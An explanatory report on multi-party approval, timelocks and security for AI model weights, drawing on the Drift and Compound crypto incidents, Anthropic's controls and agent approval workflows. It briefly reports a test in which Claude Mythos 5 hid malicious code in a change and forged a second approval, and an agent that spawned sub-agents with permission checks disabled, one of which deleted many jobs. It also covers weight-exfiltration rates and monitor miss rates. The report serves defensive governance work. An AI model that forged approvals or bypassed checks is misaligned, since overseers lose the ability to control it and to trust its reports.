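### Drift's missing timelock

On blockchains, developers use a timelock, a program that holds an approved change for a set time before it takes effect. Anyone can see the pending change, and the timelock may let someone cancel it.

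Drift was a large exchange on the Solana blockchain, and a small group called the Security Council controlled its settings. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* describes how attackers used that group:

1. Between March 23 and March 30, 2026, they set up accounts that let people sign transactions in advance without the signatures expiring. They tricked council members into signing transactions that looked routine but contained hidden administrative powers.
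2. On March 27, Drift moved the council to a new arrangement in which two of five members could approve a change, with no timelock.
3. On April 1, the attackers submitted the signed transactions. These made Drift accept a nearly worthless token, which the attackers had created, as security for withdrawals, and raised the withdrawal limits.
4. The attackers then took real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

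*Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) quotes Drift's first public statement, which described a rapid takeover of the council's powers. Drift later put the loss at $295 million. Like the Binance theft, which took about twenty minutes, this one was too fast for people to interrupt once the money started moving.

A 24-hour timelock would have given people an earlier chance to intervene, after the attackers had changed the settings but before they had taken any money. Accepting an obscure token and lifting the withdrawal limits should look suspicious to anyone who reads the change. But the council members had already signed it without understanding it, so showing it to them again in the same form might have achieved nothing. For the delay to help, someone else would have needed a readable description of what the change did.

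Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* makes timelocks a condition of reopening and combines them with alerts, monitoring and a separate signing device. It also removes the feature that let signatures stay valid indefinitely. That matters because a timelock has to start when someone submits the transaction. If it started at the first signature, attackers could collect signatures and wait out the delay before anyone else saw the change.

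Drift did not stop its exchange until 18:31 UTC, more than two hours after the last time it considered prices unaffected. A delay at Wormhole, another company's service for moving tokens between blockchains, then held two of the thieves' transfers until late July. One contained about 558 ether, worth roughly $1.3 million at the price Drift used, while the thieves' own wallets held about $293 million.

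### Compound's slow repair

Compound lets people lend and borrow cryptocurrency, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its program. On September 29, 2021, a change they had approved, Proposal 62, took effect with a bug that gave some users far too much COMP. Anyone could see the problem, but nobody could stop the payments. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were no administrator controls to turn them off.

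Any repair to Compound needed a review period, a vote and a timelock, which together took seven days. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that this process was meant to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through. Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the payments. He canceled it on October 6, after the vote, because it would have broken other companies' services that collected COMP automatically. A different fix took effect on October 8.

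The wait was expensive because users took nearly 200,000 more excess tokens, worth about $60 million at the time, after the problem was public. They had claimed about 168,000 when The Block published its early report. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), they eventually claimed about 363,000 and returned 163,000. Users could have claimed another 130,000, but these stayed in the contract.

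The delay also hadn't prevented the bug. Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, several community members had checked it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. Voters could have rejected the change, but they didn't recognize the error. A longer wait would have helped only if somebody had used the time to test the code.

Tally, which makes software for such votes, discussed two ways to speed up repairs. A small group could hold emergency powers, as at Compound's competitor Aave, or urgent proposals could have a shorter delay but need more votes. Both bring back some of the risk the delay was meant to remove, since attackers would try to take control of the group or have their own proposal treated as urgent.

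### Slow to grant, fast to stop

Drift and Compound suggest the usual compromise, which is to make it slow to grant power or release money and fast to revoke power or stop a payment. The detection model leads to the same rule. Let E be the expected loss from letting a request through immediately (the chance that it is bad times the damage it would do), and let d be the cost of each hour of waiting. If people always manage to cancel the bad requests they notice, the total cost of a delay T is:

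Cost = dT + E × 2^(−T/m)

The cost is lowest at:

T = m × log₂(E ln 2 / (md))

If this gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

Suppose one large refund in a thousand is bad and costs the shop $4,000, so E is $4. If each hour of waiting costs 5 cents in customer goodwill and the median detection time is 12 hours, the best delay is about 26 hours. Now suppose the agent is paying out $500 an hour in wrong refunds, and an employee asks to pause it. Even if a mistaken pause also had an expected cost of $4, the formula would give a delay of zero.

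Security fixes are an exception for the same reason, because attackers may already be using the flaw. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. But insanitybit points out that an attacker could get around the delay by publishing a poisoned version, then reporting a vulnerability in the previous one so that tools install the "fix" without waiting. In an experimental feature of Cargo, Rust's package manager, a developer who wants a new version early must name that exact version, and the project's files record the choice. This is slower than an automatic exemption, but a false report alone can't bypass the delay.

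The compromise also fails when one action both stops something and releases something. Compound's repair would have ended the overpayments, but it was also new code that would control a lot of money. The faulty Proposal 62 had also included a bug fix. It is safer to separate the two steps, so that one person could pause payments at once while the code that restarts them goes through the full wait. AWS does this with encryption keys, which it disables immediately but deletes only after at least a week.

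The objection to Proposal 63 shows that even a pause can do damage. A shop that stops all refunds for an hour annoys some customers, but a hospital that stops an agent from ordering medicine could harm patients. When a pause could cause that kind of harm, a company has to decide in advance which parts of the system can stop safely.

Some actions that look protective give someone more power. If a thief can remove approvers immediately, she can remove everyone who would object to her. The shop could let anyone suspend an approver at once, but keep the number of required approvals the same and make replacements wait. Canceling the removal of somebody's access should count as granting access, because it lets a thief keep a stolen account. Shortening a delay should require waiting out the old delay. Otherwise, whoever controls the setting can reduce it to zero and act a minute later.

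### Who may cancel

Canceling should usually take fewer people than approving. Suppose each of the shop's six finance managers has an independent 30% chance of noticing a bad refund and objecting in time. If any one of them can cancel it, the shop stops 88% of bad refunds. If two have to object, it stops only 58%.

The drawback is that one thief or spiteful account holder can block everything. At the 1% risk per account used earlier, there is a 5.9% chance that a thief has at least one of the six accounts. She can't pay herself by canceling requests, but she could hold up refunds for weeks or block the replacement of a stolen password. The system should record who canceled and why, and let a larger group overrule the objection. That group should include people who didn't approve the original request. Otherwise, the same two managers could approve it again.

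A right to cancel can also be used to overrule a legitimate decision. In July 2024, a large COMP holder known as Humpy proposed putting 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product linked to his group. Voters had rejected two earlier versions, but this one passed on July 28 with nearly 52% of the vote. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reported that the transfer was due on July 30 and warned that it would give the group extraordinary control over later votes.

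Opponents used the two days to prepare a response. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* describes how they backed Proposal 290, which would have given a small community group control of the timelock and possibly the power to cancel approved transactions. Humpy canceled his proposal before the money moved. The Defiant's *Compound agrees to distribute 30% of reserves to COMP stakers* reports that he did so under the threat of Proposal 290, as part of a deal that gave token holders a share of Compound's reserves.

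Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the vote was an attack. Humpy's critics could say the delay saved $24 million and control of the system, while someone who voted for the proposal could say that a small group used the delay to undo a result it disliked and could block any later vote the same way. Compound could have limited the group's power by letting it postpone a transaction once, for a fixed time, and then holding a second vote that the group couldn't cancel.

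## Who can release or copy a model's weights?

At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to a model's weights needs a second employee's approval. In its published descriptions of this control, the company doesn't say whether one administrator could change it, or how many people must approve moving weights to another company's data center. Nobody can recall a copy that has left the developer's control, so approvals and waiting periods have to take effect before the file moves.

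### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer stores a model's weights, often many billions of learned numbers, in a file. Anyone who has that file and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission. In a 2025 report on its security, Anthropic explained that a thief could run its model on outside computers, where the company's monitoring and safeguards would not apply.

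Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a server and get answers back, and the developer can end this access at any time. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models after the key was canceled.

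A developer can also authorize an export of its model's weights. It then chooses the recipient and can use a contract to require good security and inspections, which it can't do when weights are stolen. But in both cases, the developer can't confirm that every copy has been deleted.

The rules on who may authorize an export also affect what counts as theft. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations for policymakers, classifies "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights as a critical safety incident. If a company lets its chief executive approve exports alone, a copy the executive sends to a friend might count as authorized.

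### Reading the weights

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and must "obtain authorization from a second party at the time of the request", as Anthropic put it in 2025. The permission expires automatically. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a control that requires "a second employee to approve access requests for model weights", so an AI reviewer wouldn't qualify.

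Quorum approval suits this decision because engineers may need the files often. A colleague can respond in minutes, while waiting several days each time would slow their work. The physical keys help because software can't easily imitate a second person who has to touch a device, whereas accounts alone are easier to fake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, with normal safeguards off, hid malicious code in a change to a real open source project, then produced an approval from a second account it controlled.

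The official process for accessing the weights requires two people, but there may be ways around that requirement. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, without specifying which controls had them. An exception that let someone skip the second approver would allow one person to access the weights alone.

Some employees may not need to request access. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Access to a system doesn't always include the ability to copy its files. Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders. Two-party approval should make theft harder for a dishonest employee, but the company doesn't claim it would be enough to stop one.

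Somebody also maintains the software that enforces the two-party rule. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and uses Claude to help review routine changes. Its 2025 report doesn't give the number of people who must approve a change to the rule itself.

AI agents can bypass permission checks without anyone intending it. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company found out because of the deletion, not through its monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Nothing indicates that these agents touched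 any weights, but an agent that can read a weights file and runs without permission checks can copy the file without anyone's approval.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to eventually set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before being caught.

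Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in two bytes, which makes a file of 2 terabytes. A thief could shrink the file to a quarter of that size by rounding the numbers, at some cost in quality. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate at which it can leave:

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 terabytes) | Rounded file (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
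| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

This delays the thief even after they have bypassed every approval gate. If staff take a median of three days to notice the unusual traffic, the detection model in the previous section gives a 99.5% chance that they notice within 23 days, but only 74% within 5.8 days. Noticing the theft protects the model only if the thief loses access before the whole file is out, because an incomplete model is much less useful.

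The limit on upload speed has to cover all outgoing traffic together. If it applied to each connection separately, a thief could open a hundred connections and copy the weights a hundred times faster. Raising the limit should take two people, because an administrator who could change it alone could raise it a thousandfold and cut the copying time from 23 days to 33 minutes. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk.

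### Moving weights to another site

Developers often run their models in other companies' data centers, which requires putting the weights there. Anthropic offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and supplies a version for national security work inside Amazon's classified clouds.

Partners must have security equivalent to Anthropic's own, including code review by more than one person and "access approval controls for model deployments", according to Anthropic's 2025 report. The report doesn't specify how many people must give that approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. This review covers the agreement, not each file Anthropic later sends under it.

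Anthropic also has technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. To send weights to a new site, someone has to extend the perimeter or make an exception. If one administrator can do that, that person may be able to transfer weights alone, whatever the contract requires.

Each additional site is another place where the rules can fail. If four sites each have an independent 5% chance of a flaw that lets one person copy the weights, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With ten sites, it is about 40%.

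Separation of duties fits this kind of transfer well. One engineer can prepare the file, someone else can approve the destination, and a person at the receiving site can confirm that the right file arrived. The approval should be valid only for that exact model and destination, so that an agent can't send a newer model or use a different storage account. A delay of a few days is acceptable when the developer has planned the transfer weeks ahead.

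Encryption can keep a transfer reversible until the recipient gets the key. The developer sends an encrypted file and keeps the key until the waiting period ends, when two people release it. If someone finds a problem before then, the developer withholds the key and the recipient can't use the file. After the recipient has decrypted the file, the developer has to rely on the contract.

### Publishing the weights

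The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama and Google with Gemma. Anthropic has described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. But a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after publication can't withdraw the copies people already have, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

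Anthropic's general deployment rules involve at least two people. Anthropic says its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report and any deployment plans that depend on it. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Changes to the policy also need the board's approval. The weakness is that the officer is an employee and may find it hard to refuse the chief executive.

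Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its former safety targets, includes one that let a single officer approve a more reversible step. The Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary internal use of a new model before its audit was complete, but the audit and another approval had to follow within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026. A late audit can still be useful for an internal model, because the company can switch the model off.

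A long delay makes the most sense for publishing weights. The developer knows the date in advance, few emergencies require publication, and a mistake could be permanent. The delay should start when the developer has fixed the exact file, and restart if anyone changes it. During that time, people other than the approvers can test the final version and object. The developer can also offer the model through its own servers first, where it can see how people misuse the model and still withdraw access.

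During the delay, a competitor may publish first. The delay also applies only to the planned release, so if an employee leaks the file on the third day of a two-week wait, the remaining eleven days don't help. An engineer or partner who already has a usable copy can publish it without going through the company's approval process, so a strict publication rule works only if the rules for reading and moving the weights are also strict.

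### RAND's security levels

The common scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company.

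The report defines five security levels. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs. The third is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insider threats, and the fifth to stop a state that has made the developer a priority target, as the talk *Security* explains. A 2026 standard for the fifth level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aims to stop "top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

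RAND also lists controls for weights, including encrypting them and restricting access by role. A role limits who can reach the file but doesn't by itself require two of those people to agree. At the 1% risk per account used earlier, cutting a role from thirty people to five lowers the chance that a thief holds at least one of their accounts from 26% to 5%. Requiring any two of the five to approve lowers the thief's chance of having enough accounts to 0.1%.

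*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly the third level. Anthropic recommends security close to the fourth level for the whole industry once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its recommendations for the industry unless others do. The gap could matter soon, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027.

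Closing the gap may require networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic lists two-party approval among its controls, but outsiders don't know how well it works. In February 2026 Anthropic redacted part of a footnote to its description of the control, for public safety. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company again listed ten controls, including two-party approval for weight access, and redacted caveats on six without saying which. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but readers can't tell whether the redacted text describes a minor technicality or a group of administrators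 who don't need a second approver.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed the first design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the section didn't adequately support its case. That review covered automated research, not weight security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

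Anthropic also said in the August report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. That would include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but a competitor's opinion is weaker evidence than an audit of each company would be.

An auditor could test whether an AI developer's two-party approval works. The developer would create a decoy weights file, and the auditor would ask one engineer and one administrator to each try to copy it alone, using the access they already have. The auditor should repeat the test at partner sites and with an AI agent that uses an employee's login. The public report could give the number of successful attempts without explaining how they worked.

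### The EU code and the White House accord

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy might look like. It is based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR warns that the example may not fully follow the code, so a developer that adopts it still has to compare its approval rules with the code's text.

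In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

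Audits and board oversight don't necessarily add a second approver. An auditor could confirm that the one person allowed to export weights had followed the company's procedure, and a board could learn about an export a month later. Both checks might deter abuse, but they would happen after the weights had been exported.

The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters. They could require two people to approve any copy of the weights and any change to that rule. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, which would make the exact wording matter much more. A standard that required only "appropriate approval" would still allow a single approver.

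### Should one executive be able to act alone?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that no executive should control advanced AI systems alone. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has normally needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, whoever controlled those systems would need far fewer accomplices, and perhaps none.

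Requiring approval to copy weights addresses only part of this danger. A chief executive who can have the model run on the company's own servers doesn't need a private copy. An executive might also have the model retrained to obey one person. To prevent both, the company would need a second approver for powerful internal uses and for changes to the model, as well as for copying weights.

Anthropic recommends something similar for the industry once AI can automate research. Developers would restrict and monitor insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that none of them could get around the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by insiders. These records would help against a CEO only if the alerts went to someone the CEO couldn't dismiss or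 overrule.

A company sometimes needs a leader who can act quickly, for instance when a model is attacking someone else's computers. This is a good reason to let one person shut a model down, but not to let one person export it or remove its safeguards.

Another objection is that a second approval would slow careful companies while reckless ones go ahead. Anthropic makes this argument about one developer pausing while others continue, saying that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument is less convincing here, because a second approval for an export might take an hour, while a pause could last months.

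A harder problem is that two approvers may not be independent of each other. A founder and a loyal deputy could satisfy a two-person rule, and the board might be full of the founder's friends. Adding more executives doesn't help much if they all owe their jobs to the same person. An approver from outside the company would be more independent, but might rely on the founder's staff to explain what the model can do. A government official would also be independent of the company, but would give the state a say over a technology it could misuse.

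## Which actions deserve more than one approver, and what does it cost?

An action deserves more than one approver if it could do serious damage and the company can't make it small or reversible. Usually only a few actions meet both conditions, such as permanent deletions, payments to new payees, grants of administrator access and changes to the approval rules themselves. The extra work depends mainly on how many requests reach people. On OpenAI's illustrative figures, two people would make 1,440 decisions if they reviewed every request to leave the sandbox, but 6 if they reviewed only the cases that its coding agent brought back to the user.

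### A procedure for removing single approval points

A company can work through six steps. The order saves effort, because an action that becomes reversible in step 3 may not need another approver in step 5.

1. List the actions that nobody could undo in time or at acceptable cost.
2. Find the smallest sufficient group for each action, counting every route to it.
3. Make the action reversible where possible, or cap its size.
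4. Remove the standing permissions that let the action skip its gate.
5. Add a second approver, a delay or both to whatever still needs protection.
6. Plant bad requests and count how many the gate stops.

Suppose a software company with forty engineers and a three-person finance team starts by asking each team which actions it couldn't put right by the next morning. The answers include deleting a database, paying a new payee and giving someone administrator access. The company then adds two more actions to the list. One is changing the approval rules, because that could allow any of the other actions, and the other is routine deployment, because agents do it so often.

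In the second step, several actions turn out to have a smallest sufficient group of one. Any engineer can ask an agent for a change and approve it alone, any of the three finance staff can add a payee, and any of the five administrators can appoint another administrator or edit the approval rules. For deleting the database, the number is zero, because the agents can read a file containing a token that allows it.

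In the third step, the company keeps the previous version of its software ready and releases each change to 5% of customers first. It can recover deleted databases for a week and keeps backups in an account that no agent can reach. It can't make payments reversible, so it caps the first payment to a new payee at $2,000 until the supplier confirms the money has arrived.

A cap is only as safe as the process for setting it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets the maximum the agent may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. This limits the agent well, but if the director can set the cap alone, someone who took over the director's account could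 raise it.

The fourth step matters because people grant standing permissions far more freely than they realize. Trębacz and colleagues studied OpenAI's use of Codex and found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found one settings file that always let the agent start a copy of itself with the checks off. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, asks for permission to edit files in each new session, but approval for a shell command is permanent.

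AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command, type of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It says higher-risk actions should either have no standing permission or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. It also advises against approving all future operations of one type. The company in the example deletes the database token and gives the other tokens expiry dates.

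### Rules for five actions

The company then chooses a rule for each action. The person who asks an agent to act counts as one of the people who must agree, and can't also be an approver.

| Action | Protection already in place | Who must agree | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deployment | Old version ready; 5% of customers first | The requester and one engineer who knows the code | None |
| Database deletion | Recoverable for a week; separate backups | The requester and one other engineer | One week before permanent erasure |
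| New payee | $2,000 cap on the first payment | Two of the three finance staff | One working day |
| Administrator grant | Access expires after eight hours | The requester and two administrators | None |
| Change to the approval rules | Old rules saved | Three people, one of them from outside the team that wants the change | Three working days |

The company asks for a second reviewer on deployments that convert customer records, because restoring the old program doesn't restore the old data. Routine deployments don't need one because the company can reverse them quickly.

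For a new payee, one finance employee enters the details and another calls the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, because a fraudulent invoice may list the fraudster's phone number. In a team of three, if each colleague is independently reachable 90% of the time, at least one of the other two is available for 99% of requests. Requiring both would cut that to 81%.

Granting administrator access requires three people because of what the new administrator can do with it. The access expires after eight hours, but that is long enough to copy a customer list. Changing the rules also requires three people, to match the strictest action they govern. Erasing a database before the week is up counts as a rule change, so it requires three people too.

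### Testing the gate

Companies are most likely to skip the sixth step. The company could plant a request to pay a supplier at an account number that is two digits off and belongs to the company itself, or a request to delete a decoy database that looks like the real one. It should plant these rarely, among good requests, because people who expect a trick every morning will read more carefully than they normally would.

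A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If approvers stop 18 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a gate catches at least 95% of such requests, the company would need 59 catches in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. It can spread these tests over a year. Recording each approver's answer separately would also let it measure how often both miss the same request.

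IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, because few rejections and quick answers may mean approvers have stopped reading the requests. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, since an approver who rejects nothing may be careless or may have received nothing worth rejecting. Results from planted requests are less ambiguous because the company already knows the right answer to each one.

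The company should test whether approval can be bypassed, as well as testing the approvers. It could ask one administrator to try to appoint another without anyone else's approval, and tell an agent to delete the decoy database without approval. For the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA similarly recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work.

### How many decisions reach people

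In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 requests went to the automated reviewer and 3 came back to the user. If two people each reviewed all 720, they would make 1,440 decisions. That would take about 13 hours of combined work at 33 seconds a decision, the median for the fullest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing only the 3 would require 6 decisions and take about three minutes.

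But a filter can wrongly hold back requests that people should see. Suppose 20 of the 720 requests went beyond what the user wanted. A reviewer that catches 90.3% of such requests, as OpenAI's did in tests, would approve about 2 of them, and neither approver would know. The filter may also be weaker on some of the most important actions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection, but 90.2% once the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let the cases it missed through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. A company with only one copy of its customer database might consider a deletion more serious than they did.

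It is safer to send every listed irreversible action to two people, regardless of the filter's result. If 15 of the 720 requests were listed actions, then with the 3 referred cases the two people would make 36 decisions in total, or about 20 minutes of work. The sorting should follow fixed rules. AWS warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause it to label a dangerous request as low-risk.

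This estimate comes from one company's coding work. The load on approvers would be much higher for a finance agent if half of its actions were payment requests, as they might be. A company should count a week of its own requests before choosing a rule.

### How AWS and Singapore sort actions

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but an operator is notified. High-risk or irreversible actions require a person's explicit approval.

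AWS's security guidance is stricter. It lets agents act without approval only when they are reading data, and requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes. An agent correcting a typing error in a customer's address could therefore need approval under AWS's guidance but not under the other page's. AWS calls for stricter controls on payments, deletions and outside communications, but lets each company decide whether that means one reviewer, several, or confirmation through a separate channel, so a company could follow the guidance fully and still let one person approve the deletion of its main database.

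Singapore's IMDA framework is voluntary guidance for any organization that uses agents. It recommends a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database outside its job, and at any limits users set for themselves. Its advice on oversight doesn't specify how many people must approve.

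AWS wants the approval request to include the agent's reasoning, while IMDA prefers a short, clear request and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. For a new payee, the company would do better to put the account number and the supplier's contract at the top and the agent's explanation below. If no supervisor can be reached, IMDA would deny the action, and AWS usually would too, after trying other reviewers.

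In IMDA's case study, the automation company Dayos decided how much approval each type of IT request needed by scoring its severity, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, with only the requesting user's confirmation. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

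Dayos counts everything in the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An administrator can cancel a password reset, but can't undo what a thief did with the account before the next audit. Access requests need sorting by what the access allows, because letting someone read the payroll can do harm, unlike letting them read the office seating plan.

### The case against approval boards

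The best-known evidence against adding approvals comes from DORA, a research program, now part of Google, that surveys software teams. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that approval by an outside manager or change board correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. They called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

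DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes similar results from 2019 and a likely reason for them. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. DORA also found that teams did better when everyone understood how to get a change approved, and explaining that process takes little effort.

Surveys like these can't prove that boards cause the delays or fail to prevent mistakes, because a company whose systems keep breaking may set up a board in response. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not. This suggests that heavy, uniform approval is more of a problem than approval in general.

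The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved over 90% of the major ones they considered. Some boards rejected nothing in 2019. sysdesign-wiki, a set of notes on system design that quotes the review, argues that a board that approves everything can't be filtering out risk. But perhaps engineers prepared their changes better because they had to face a board. The approval rate, like the one for Claude Code's prompts, is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes deserved rejection.

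None of this research compared one approver with two for deleting a database or adding a new payee. DORA objects to distant committees that review every change and recommends review by a colleague instead. It also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, which is a reason to require two approvers for only a few actions.

DORA's 2024 survey linked greater AI use to a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. A year later, speed had recovered but stability had not, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the continued instability to weak controls later in the delivery process, and recommends automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. These practices help a team catch or reverse a bad change, so the recommendation supports putting reversibility before extra approvers.

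A company that introduces agents and new approval rules together may struggle to tell which is slowing it down. DORA's May 2026 report describes productivity dipping for one to three months before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Managers could easily blame the second approver for that dip.

### Review queues for AI-written code

Reviewers' time is becoming scarcer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers made more comments.

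Chris Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes a November update covering 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, but the time from opening to approval rose by 56.1%, and the wait for a reviewer by 59.9%. Firms finished 13.7% more tasks, a result the researchers considered borderline. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

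Woodruff thinks reviewers are catching the bad code and sending it back, though he had expected them to approve the extra code with little scrutiny. The 38.6% rise in comments per change supports his view, but he notes that the data includes no production outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

Other sources also find that more code hasn't meant much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) concludes that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain before release. In a 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains, teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*). CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, analyzed more than 22 million automated runs from August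 2026. Work on unfinished changes had grown 40% since the first quarter, but most teams weren't delivering faster (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*).

Suppose each of the company's forty engineers opens five pull requests a week and a review takes 15 minutes. Adding a second review to all 200 would take 50 hours a week, more than one engineer's full-time job. If review work then grew by 43.4%, Chen and Stratton's estimate of the increase after firms adopted agents, the second reviews would take about 72 hours. Requiring them only for the riskiest tenth of pull requests would reduce that to about seven hours. Amazon's 90-day rule was similarly selective, covering only systems that directly affect shoppers.

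It may also be hard to find a second reviewer who can judge the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Perhaps four of the forty engineers understand the payment code. Requiring two of them on every change would give those four most of the review queue.

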